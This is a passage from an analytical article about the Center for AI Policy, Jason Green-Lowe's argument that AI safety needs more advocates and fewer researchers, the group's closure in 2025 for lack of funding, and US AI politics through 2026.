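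Counting all ten CAIP employees as advocates overstates the number of advocates, since at least one was a policy analyst and would count as a researcher under his rules. But researchers outnumber advocates by more than two to one under every choice in the table.

Outsiders cannot easily check which people and organisations he included, because he did not publish the list. Some groups on it preferred to look like ordinary think tanks, and he feared that naming them would start a separate quarrel. He offered to show the list privately to people with a specific concern about his method. A year later, Segerie repeated the figure of 3.6 without making a new count, so his article does not confirm it.

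### Levels removed from a law

Green-Lowe argued that this ratio was backwards because researchers help only by making advocates more effective. He compared researchers to surveyors on a building site. One full-time surveyor is well worth employing in a crew of 1,000, because better plans help everyone, but in a crew of two, both people should be building. A site with one carpenter and five surveyors would build more houses if one of the surveyors retrained as a carpenter, even if the retraining took six months.

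He then sorted governance work by how many steps separate it from a change in developers' incentives:

- Level 0 is government action, such as passing a law or prosecuting a company.
- Level 1 is advocacy aimed at the people who can take that action.
- Level 2 is drafting the bills, contracts or standards that advocates promote, along with supporting work such as polls.
- Level 3 is commentary on a particular policy, or the suggestion of a new one.
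- Level 4 is theory, forecasting and general surveys of a subject.

His examples of level 4 included *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 73-page paper by the think tank RAND. It examined whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, bioweapons or geoengineering, found an extinction threat at least possible in each case, and recommended more research. Green-Lowe thought it was good scholarship but found nothing in it that a particular official could act on. For the paper to affect a developer, somebody would have to use it to improve a policy idea, somebody else would have to draft the policy, and an advocate would have to persuade a politician to enact it. He expected one of these steps to fail because the country had fewer than 60 advocates.

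Green-Lowe wanted most of the field at level 1 and perhaps 10% or 20% at level 2. He thought researchers who could not become advocates should at least move down a level. He also challenged them to get each paper to someone with authority, and to spend 5% of the time the paper had taken on doing so, or eight hours for a four-week paper.

The scale is useful for asking who will read a paper and what they will do next, but it is a less reliable measure of value. Mowshowitz was doing level 3 work when he criticized CAIP's 2024 bill, but he identified the clause on reviving cancelled rules, which was a fair reason for opponents to attack the bill. Green-Lowe's general reply to such points was that the news and the strength of a coalition usually decide whether a bill passes, so the movement should try many reasonable bills instead of waiting for a perfect one. But Congress rarely goes back to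 fix its laws, so careful criticism before a bill passes is worth more than he allowed.

### Orphaned policies

Green-Lowe believed the shortage of advocates had left many policies "orphaned", meaning that researchers had studied them but nobody had drafted or promoted them. He listed eleven, including a crisis hotline between governments, compulsory insurance for AI developers and easier visas for AI researchers.

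One was a waiver of antitrust law, which competing companies can break by agreeing on how to run their businesses. That risk gives executives a reason, or an excuse, to avoid talks on shared safety standards. In 2021, the research group LawAI proposed that the government promise not to prosecute companies for such talks. According to Green-Lowe, nobody had written the letter that the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division would have to sign, or asked for the signature.

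Green-Lowe thought researchers could do much of this drafting themselves, and that it would teach them things they would not find in academic papers. Congressional offices that saw CAIP's bill often asked which department should run the proposed agency. CAIP's staff talked to employees of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, learned that the institute did not want to enforce safety rules, and concluded that the Commerce Department would need a new office.

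Some of the eleven ideas were less neglected than the name suggests. Several state legislatures had considered changes to liability law, and Senator Tom Cotton had introduced a bill to track the location of exported chips, which CAIP endorsed. In such cases, Green-Lowe complained that important details were still missing.

A commenter objected that the movement should have far more ideas than drafts. The commenter argued that a few policies probably produce most of the benefit and that some promising ones turn out to be useless or harmful, so people should discard many at each stage. The commenter thought only three of the eleven policies were both clearly good and important. Green-Lowe agreed that five or ten ideas for every draft might be reasonable, but he objected to spending five or ten times as many hours on ideas as on drafts, since an idea should take much less time to produce. His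 reply is fair, but it depends on people being able to tell good ideas from bad ones quickly, and the commenter was unsure whether even visa reform would help, because it might let in spies.

### What his formula implies

Green-Lowe summed up his argument by saying that the value of governance work is something like Q × P, the quality of the movement's ideas multiplied by the power of its advocacy. By this formula, even the best ideas achieve nothing without advocacy, but strong advocacy for a worthless policy also achieves nothing.

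He did not extend the formula himself, but a simple extension shows what his conclusion requires. Suppose a movement has a fixed number of staff, divided into R researchers and A advocates, who cost the same and can change jobs. Let quality grow as R^a and power as A^b, where a larger exponent means that extra staff make more difference. The movement wants to maximise R^a × A^b. At the best split, moving one person either way gains nothing, so a/R = b/A, which gives R/A = a/b.

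If the two exponents are equal, the movement should have as many researchers as advocates. Advocates should outnumber researchers only if b is greater than a. The formula still partly supports Green-Lowe, because a ratio of 3.6 researchers to one advocate would be right only if a were 3.6 times b. If both exponents were 1, moving ten people from research to advocacy would cut the number of researchers by 5% and raise the number of advocates by 18%, increasing the product by about 12%.

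His building-site comparison implies that b is greater, since extra carpenters keep adding houses until the site is full, while extra surveyors soon run out of useful work. This seems plausible with only 56 advocates, but he gave no measurement of either effect, and congressional staff have fixed hours, which must eventually limit the gains from advocacy.

A paper also differs from a surveyor because any number of people can use it at once. Advocates in Brussels, a company's safety team and a future regulator can all use the same paper, so its value does not depend only on how many advocates work in Washington. But advocates can also keep using existing papers, which makes a new one less valuable.

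Segerie wanted a ratio closer to one to one, or perhaps three advocates for every researcher. Under the formula, the three-to-one ratio would require b to be three times a. He called his estimate rough and warned readers that his own think tank does this kind of work.

### Whether to wait

Some people agreed that the movement would eventually need advocates but thought it was too early to hire them. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, wrote in 2021 that there was no consensus on the best response to AI. By 2023 he tentatively supported some policies. Green-Lowe thought even this caution was out of date by 2025. In his view, experts already knew enough to justify requiring developers to consult an auditor, insurer or regulator before releasing a billion-dollar model.

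He supported this with a calculation. If a life is worth $1 million, a 0.1% chance of preventing a billion deaths is worth $1 trillion, about a thousand times CAIP's estimate of the yearly cost of its bill. The arithmetic is correct, but almost any policy would pass this test, because at these values a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the deaths would cover a year's costs. An equally small chance that the law made a catastrophe more likely would cancel that benefit, so the argument depends on his confidence that the policies help at all.

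The policy writer Anton Leicht raised a different worry, that a premature campaign strengthens the other side. His example was the California bill SB 1047. According to Carnegie Endowment (2024), its supporters believed amendments between February and August had largely settled concerns about open-source AI, but the governor vetoed it anyway. Leicht feared that if even California had rejected a fairly modest law, politicians elsewhere would conclude that the case for such laws was weak. In *The End of the Beginning for AI Policy* (Tech Policy Press, 2024), he argued that advocates now faced organised, well-funded opposition and that regulators had already suffered political damage.

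Green-Lowe answered that the opposition would have appeared whenever somebody introduced a serious bill. In 2024 Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together employed 299 federal lobbyists, most of whom would have had jobs even without an AI safety movement. A bill takes months to pass, so at least one of them would notice it. Advocates would also have been criticized if they had waited. People would have doubted their sincerity if they had warned of disaster for years without proposing a law, or asked why they hid the danger if they had kept quiet.

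This shows that advocates could not have avoided a fight, but Leicht's point was about losing one. A defeat can discourage other lawmakers even if the opponents were always there, so advocates still have reason to choose their first fights carefully.

Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), made a stronger argument against a mass campaign. A popular movement needs simple demands that stay the same for years, while useful AI policy changes with the technology. People worried about jobs or the environment might also take the movement over. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed federal ban on state AI laws, and Leicht thought they did so partly because they believed the public opposition was genuine. If safety funders had organised that opposition, supporters of the ban could have dismissed it as fake. These objections apply to the volunteer movement Green-Lowe wanted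 to build but not to most of CAIP's daily work, since Leicht valued expert advocacy and feared that a popular movement would discredit it.

### Party politics and lack of skill

Green-Lowe was more concerned that one party would come to see AI safety as the other party's cause. He thought advocates could avoid this by training for about four hours each, hiring staff from both parties, and endorsing only bills with sponsors from both.

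A commenter on LessWrong answered that Republicans had been fairly neutral on AI safety but had already turned against it, solely because advocates had taken technical proposals to the Biden administration and it had adopted some of them. Green-Lowe replied that the Republican staffers he met in 2025 were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risks and were waiting for the Trump administration to take a position.

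He did agree that Biden's 2023 executive order had been a mistake for the movement. Only one party supported it, and it asked companies to report safety test results but would not have stopped them from releasing a model that did badly. The commenter thought reporting would still have pushed companies to fix what they found, and that an executive order was understandable for people who expected Congress to do nothing in time. Green-Lowe ended by calling bipartisan advocacy "harmless".

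That was too strong, because a bill with sponsors from both parties can still contain terms that advocates think do more harm than good. Leicht, in *The Flood* (2026), described the Great American AI Act, a draft bill by the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte. It would have turned the most ambitious state rules on frontier AI into federal law, in exchange for overriding many other state laws. Prominent AI safety groups rejected it forcefully.

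Others doubted that the movement had enough skilled people to lobby well. Green-Lowe answered that people learn politics by doing it, and that a nervous beginner could start with an uncontroversial bill or in state politics. To hire more experienced staff, he suggested paying recruiters about 20% of a new employee's salary and offering contracts long enough to attract people with families and mortgages. CAIP had taken all of 2024 to hire its team of ten, partly because he did the early interviews himself while its budget was uncertain. His plan could have produced more advocates, but they would still have needed time to build relationships in Washington.

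### The legislative timetable

Time was also his main reason for acting at once. Green-Lowe estimated that a bill introduced in May 2025 with passionate bipartisan support would need at least six to nine months to pass. The responsible agency would then need several months to hire staff and several more to write the rules, which usually take effect a few months later. On this optimistic schedule, the rules would start to work by about October 2027. If advocates first had to spend three years building a mass movement, companies would not change their behaviour until about 2030.

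Green-Lowe wanted rules in place well before superintelligence because he feared that AI companies would soon be too powerful to regulate. Once the armed forces depended on a company's software to control their weapons, for example, Congress would find it much harder to threaten that company with penalties.

The forecasters he cited included the AI Futures Project, which he understood to expect superintelligence in 2027 or 2028. That April, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), including CAIP's co-founder Thomas Larsen, had published the group's best-known scenario, *AI 2027*. They later explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

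By November 2026 the group expected faster progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Their most important evidence was an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI's contribution.

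If this forecast is right, it strengthens Green-Lowe's case against abstract research, because a theoretical paper that has to pass through a commentator, a drafter and an advocate before it reaches Congress will probably arrive too late. The forecast would also make further delay in hiring advocates hard to defend.

But the forecast weakens Green-Lowe's case for ordinary legislation just as much. Even on his best schedule, rules would have taken effect only in the last months of 2027. The Trahan and Obernolte proposal was still a discussion draft in mid-2026, and if it took as long as the bill in his example, its rules would take effect in late 2028. Lifland and colleagues called instead for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. Companies or a president could act faster than Congress, but Green-Lowe distrusted voluntary promises and one-party executive orders.

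That left Green-Lowe's hope that a crisis would make Congress move unusually fast. If a researcher switched to advocacy in November 2026 and needed the six months of retraining that Green-Lowe had allowed his surveyor, they would start work in May 2027. That might be early enough to help staffers prepare for an emergency, but it would be too late to get an ordinary bill passed and enforced that year.

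## The closure in 2025 and the lessons drawn for funders and careers

Green-Lowe was calling for more advocates shortly before he laid off his own. In 2024, several donors had each given CAIP a six-figure sum after one half-hour video call. He estimated that it took about 80 hours to find and recruit a new employee and one hour to raise the money to pay that person for a year, so he hired suitable people as fast as he could find them. In 2025, CAIP's funding dropped by more than half.

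The team of ten cost at least $1.6 million a year, or $133,000 a month, and more than 90% of that went to salaries and health insurance. When Green-Lowe published his appeal in May 2025, CAIP had about $150,000 left. Without new money, it could operate until the end of the month, pay staff for unused leave and close in an orderly way.

Eight funders had already turned CAIP down: Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund, the crowdfunding site Manifund, the research institute MIRI, the blogger Scott Alexander and the donor JueYan Zhang. Green-Lowe listed five remaining possible sources of money, but most would pay late, if at all. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had backed CAIP before, would probably not send money until September or October. A private donor had pledged money to a sister charity that CAIP was setting up, but the tax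 authorities had not yet processed the paperwork. Even generous funding from all five would barely have covered the year.

Green-Lowe did not think any smaller version of CAIP was worth running. It had only two lobbyists to cover all of Congress. When it had tried to work without organisers or policy experts, congressional offices asked whom it represented and got poor answers. When it offered lower salaries in 2024, the applicants had "serious and obvious problems".

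Green-Lowe denied that he had budgeted badly, arguing that a team of ten had seemed modest by 2024 standards. But CAIP had no guaranteed income and enough reserves to cover about five weeks of costs, so one bad round of funding applications was enough to close it. He also had some warning, because the Long-Term Future Fund had rejected an application in March 2024.

Readers of the appeal were divided. One gave $10,000 after sleeping on it, but wondered why CAIP had waited until it had 30 days left. Another complained that CAIP had told the AI safety community too little about its work before asking for so much. Green-Lowe answered that CAIP had published a weekly newsletter and sent reports to donors, but had asked the public for money only when institutional funders refused. A third reader warned of adverse selection: if every large funder had considered CAIP and declined to fund it, small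 donors, who knew less, should suspect that there was a good reason nobody wanted to publish.

The appeal failed. In CAIP's last newsletter, Kraus wrote that the group was closing for lack of funding, though new donations might revive it. Green-Lowe confirmed in June 2025 that it had stopped operating. He kept the corporation and the website and offered to return full time if someone paid for it.

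### The funders' reasons

Green-Lowe published the main rejection letters, of which Open Philanthropy's was the most informative. Open Philanthropy's staff admired CAIP's policy thinking and found its lobbying record better than they had first thought, but still not strong enough. They also had doubts about CAIP's "political aptitudes". They applied an "especially high bar" to 501(c)(4) groups because few donors will support them, and they thought other AI safety advocates had improved.

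Longview wrote that CAIP was doing good work but that its donors could not fund all the promising projects in AI policy. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund worried that CAIP was blurring the difference between unreliable AI and AI that might exterminate humanity, and that it would give up honesty for influence. Green-Lowe sent him three recent articles in which CAIP openly discussed extinction, but got no direct response. One adviser to the Survival and Flourishing Fund admitted to "mainly deferring to what DC people told me".

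Only some of these reasons concern CAIP's own performance. Nobody told Green-Lowe how many meetings or edited bills would have been enough, so he could not have planned to meet that standard.

Tristan Williams, a former research fellow at CAIP, asked people who knew the funders and published his account in September 2025. He found that few funders opposed all advocacy, but some feared that a weak group would use up congressional staffers' attention and leave less for a better one. Williams thought a good event could instead create more interest. Representative Foster, for example, had gone to other AI safety events since touring CAIP's exhibits. But Green-Lowe's own arithmetic supports the funders' concern, because if a staffer can spare only half an hour a year for a proposal, a poor meeting may use all of it.

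Funders also worried that advocacy could make AI safety a partisan cause or help pass a bad law that Congress would never repeal. Williams accepted that these dangers justified holding advocacy to a higher standard than research, but not one as high as funders had set. He argued that AI was becoming a political issue anyway and that careful advocates might reduce the polarisation.

Other explanations were speculation. Some commenters suspected that hostile press coverage, such as Politico's, had frightened donors. Others suspected that donors with money or friends in AI companies did not want to slow those companies down. The commenter who suggested this was not confident in it and noted as a counterexample that Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, still funded groups that wanted to slow AI down, including CAIP.

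### Green-Lowe's case against the grant-makers

In the last two posts of *An Activist View of AI Governance*, Green-Lowe blamed the funders' staffing and methods. He looked up the grant-making staff of five large AI safety funders and found one clear expert in political advocacy, five possible experts and ten people with a little political experience. He counted each possible expert as half an expert and each of the ten as 15% of one, for a total of five. By similar rules he counted 19 researchers, or 3.8 for every advocate. He inferred that grant-makers funded researchers because they found research familiar and easy to judge.

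The inference is weak. By his own count, the wider field had 3.6 researchers for every advocate, so funders who hired from it without bias would end up with about the same ratio. A lasting bias also can't explain why CAIP's income fell by half in one year. Such a bias might explain why advocacy received so little in the first place, or why funders had trouble judging a lobbying group and relied on what others said about it.

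His second complaint was that funders judged applications by instinct. Green-Lowe had spent five years helping about 30 counties award grants for homelessness services. Applicants received a written scoring guide in advance. A rehousing programme could earn up to eight points for providing the apartments it had promised and up to three for enrolling clients in health insurance. Independent judges scored whatever the organisers could not count, and everyone saw the results. He wanted AI safety funders to do the same, with points for meetings with politicians, favourable press coverage, endorsements quoted by congressional offices, and edits to bills, weighted by importance.

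One grant-maker objected that advocates would try to maximize their points, for example by arranging hundreds of meetings with irrelevant staffers. Green-Lowe replied that a funder could also score the quality of the meetings and override the total score if it gave a written reason.

The harder problem is choosing what to measure. A homeless shelter can see within a year whether its clients have homes, but Green-Lowe himself wrote that AI governance provides almost no such feedback, because civilisation either suffers a catastrophe or does not. A scoring guide would therefore have to measure activities that might lead to safety. CAIP would have scored well on meetings and badly on laws passed, and a funder would still have had to decide which mattered more. But if a funder had published that decision in 2023, CAIP could have changed its plans or declined the money, which Green-Lowe estimated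 could have saved $2 million.

Green-Lowe also liked the idea of estimating how many "micro-dooms" a project would avert, each being a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. A project that cut the risk by 0.01 percentage points would avert 100. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund had suggested this measure to him but later decided that such estimates were too hard to get right. Green-Lowe thought even a rough order of magnitude would help funders compare a lobbyist with a researcher.

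Better procedures need staff, and Green-Lowe calculated that 5% of a normal administrative budget at Open Philanthropy would pay for at least two people to work on scoring guides. Someone familiar with the Long-Term Future Fund's hiring replied that few competent people wanted to be full-time grant-makers, and that assessing a part-time candidate took as long as assessing a full-time one. Green-Lowe suggested recruiting from ordinary foundations, whose staff could check budgets and targets while part-time advisers judged the technical questions.

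### Faults inside CAIP

Williams agreed with much of this but gave CAIP more of the blame. Several people told him its worst mistake was hiring too quickly. Some employees did not suit their jobs, and the team lacked important skills, including technical expertise. A reorganisation helped but left some people in the wrong jobs. The staff also disagreed about how to pursue CAIP's mission, and two members of the founding team left early.

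People familiar with the funding told Williams that these faults, more than general opposition to advocacy, explained CAIP's trouble raising money. He changed his mind partly because of what they said. This evidence is second-hand and anonymous, but Williams, who reported it, was a former employee who wanted more money for advocacy and had little reason to exaggerate CAIP's failings. Nobody he spoke to thought CAIP had done more harm than good.

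Thomas Larsen's departure in spring 2024 probably made matters worse. By Green-Lowe's account, Larsen had found political change harder than he expected and thought CAIP was too weak to succeed before superintelligence arrived. He also preferred research and forecasting to CAIP's daily work. One commenter guessed that CAIP had raised money easily because people trusted Larsen. Green-Lowe came to agree that funders had relied "far too heavily" on Larsen's departure. But a founder's loss of confidence is evidence about an organisation, particularly for funders with no other good way of judging it.

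Haste also explains why CAIP, which raised money easily in 2024, had none to spare a year later. It committed one good year's donations to permanent salaries before it had a settled plan or a record that would persuade institutions.

### The money available for advocacy

Williams tried to estimate what share of AI safety funding went to direct advocacy. Public grant records suggested less than 2%, but many funders do not publish political grants. He was 90% confident that the true share was between 1% and 15%. Someone who knew the field gave a best guess of 2.5%. Williams put total AI safety spending at about $800 million a year, so 2.5% would be about $20 million.

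He was also unsure of the total, which he thought could be anywhere from $400 million to $2 billion. At the extremes of both ranges, advocacy could have received as little as $4 million or as much as $300 million. A rough check supports the middle of the range. CAIP cost about $160,000 per employee, so the 56 or so advocates in Green-Lowe's main count would cost $9 million a year at the same rate.

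US tax law explains part of the shortage. Donors to a 501(c)(4) group lose the tax deduction and often cannot give through a foundation, an employer's matching scheme or a donor-advised fund (an account for money already set aside for charity). Williams estimated that these restrictions excluded about 38% of American giving. The reader who sent CAIP $10,000 had more money in a donor-advised fund but could not send it to CAIP directly. A charity that gives too much to lobbying can also lose its own tax status.

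These rules give individuals with taxable income to spare an unusual chance to help. But they may know too little to choose well, as the warning about adverse selection showed. Williams offered to connect anyone giving $100,000 or more with an adviser, and planned an informal group to share recommendations with smaller donors.

### Careers in advocacy

Green-Lowe had degrees in political science and law and had worked briefly for a senator, but he still deferred to lobbyists with a decade in Washington. He concluded that research experience alone did not qualify someone to do lobbyists' work or judge it. According to Williams, most AI safety advocates already had ten or more years of experience. More than ten fellowships trained AI safety researchers, and he knew of none that led directly into advocacy.

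A young person who wanted to lobby on AI safety therefore had few places to start. Williams proposed an organisation that would select beginners, train them and place them in jobs, as Talos does for European policy and Tarbell does for journalism. He understood that Open Philanthropy was willing to consider applications to start one.

CAIP's end supports Green-Lowe's call for longer contracts for experienced lobbyists, since more training would not give them job security. By May 2025 he was encouraging his staff to look for other work. A person who leaves a secure job on Capitol Hill for a group with five weeks of cash takes a serious risk, and the group loses that person's contacts if it closes. But June 2025 was a good time for funders to hire. Green-Lowe pointed out that Washington was full of Democrats, moderate Republicans and dismissed civil servants looking for jobs.

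Republican experience was especially scarce. In *lukeprog's quick takes* on the Effective Altruism Forum, Luke Muehlhauser wrote that his team at Open Philanthropy had searched for years for right-of-centre policy groups working on catastrophic AI risk. He said they were short of promising opportunities, not money, and urged people to start such groups and apply for funding. That is a better prospect than CAIP had, though he was writing about policy groups in general, and Open Philanthropy had told CAIP that it had limited capacity to fund advocacy.

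Green-Lowe had urged people who stayed in research to draft real policy text and take their papers to officials. He later took a job that let him teach this, as a research manager at MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. According to his MATS staff profile, *Jason Green-Lowe*, he particularly enjoys helping scholars increase the impact of their policy and governance research.

His move also shows that the steady jobs were in training researchers. MATS's *Policy and Governance* describes a training track for research on subjects such as standards, monitoring and enforcement. Some of this is close to the practical drafting he wanted, but the track still trains researchers.

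Later career advice addressed his complaint about funders more than his call for lobbyists. A former grant-maker at Coefficient Giving (previously Open Philanthropy) argued that people who know AI safety well underrate grant-making compared with research and policy, and that more grant-makers would bring in more money. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, concedes that such grants are often hard to judge. Its examples of influential work that relied on donors include the advocacy campaign that stopped a federal moratorium on state AI rules.

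Another critique, *What's wrong with grantmaking*, describes a role between researcher and funder. Evan Miyazono's organisation, Atlas Computing, wants to employ full-time "field strategists" to find problems that nobody is responsible for, define them and make it easy for the right person to take them on. This resembles Green-Lowe's project of rescuing orphaned policies, but a field strategist would still need a lobbyist to take the solution to Congress.

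### AI politics after CAIP

Williams wrote in September 2025 that he knew of no advocacy group still developing a complete law against catastrophic AI risk. He wanted somebody to found a "CAIP 2.0" and had packaged CAIP's internal documents for anyone who tried. Other organisations continued to lobby on parts of the problem. Americans for Responsible Innovation had the largest team, the AI Policy Network stressed national security, and the Secure AI Project worked on state bills.

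The largest new sums went into elections. Super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited amounts for or against candidates, spent $79 million of AI money on 68 House and Senate races in the 2026 elections (Stan, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026). That is four times Williams's best guess for a year of direct advocacy, though much of the money came from opponents of strict regulation. The largest network, Leading the Future, wanted light rules and a single national law that would override state laws. Its main donors included the founders of Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

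Its rival, Public First, wanted stronger safeguards and had significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive gave $1 million to the network. The company gave millions more to an associated nonprofit, on the condition that none of it went to elections. Green-Lowe had expected AI companies to resist binding rules, but he did not foresee that one of them would become a major funder of the side seeking stronger safeguards. Public First could afford far more than CAIP ever could, but it depended heavily on a company that the rules would cover.

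The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, who ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in June 2026. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. The combined sum would have paid for CAIP's full team for 14 years. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety, so it is unclear whether the spending got either side the policy it wanted.

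By the autumn, the networks had grown cautious. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, which campaign-finance observers attributed to public anger about data centres and lost jobs. In November, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Green-Lowe had thought a mass movement was years away. Much of the opposition to AI in 2026 was about electricity, land and work, which made his plan to recruit people worried about their jobs look sensible. It also showed how easily such a movement could form around concerns other than catastrophic risk.

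He was right to expect a fight in Congress over state AI laws. The Senate removed a proposed ban on such laws in 2025, but *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republicans were seeking support for new preemption language by that November. A draft Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June 2026 would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) noted that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

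The same draft contained something close to CAIP's main demand. It would have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In May 2025, Green-Lowe had said that any binding duty on American developers was at "the very edge" of what Congress would discuss. A year later, a Republican and a Democrat proposed one together, though House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. CAIP may have helped make the idea familiar, but other groups and events could also have done so in the year after it closed.

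By September 2026, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026). McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI development but saw no quick way to pass a law. In November, Leading the Future was still campaigning for its single national rulebook. CAIP had hoped that when Congress became interested again, it would have lobbyists whom staffers already knew and trusted, but it had laid them off more than a year earlier.
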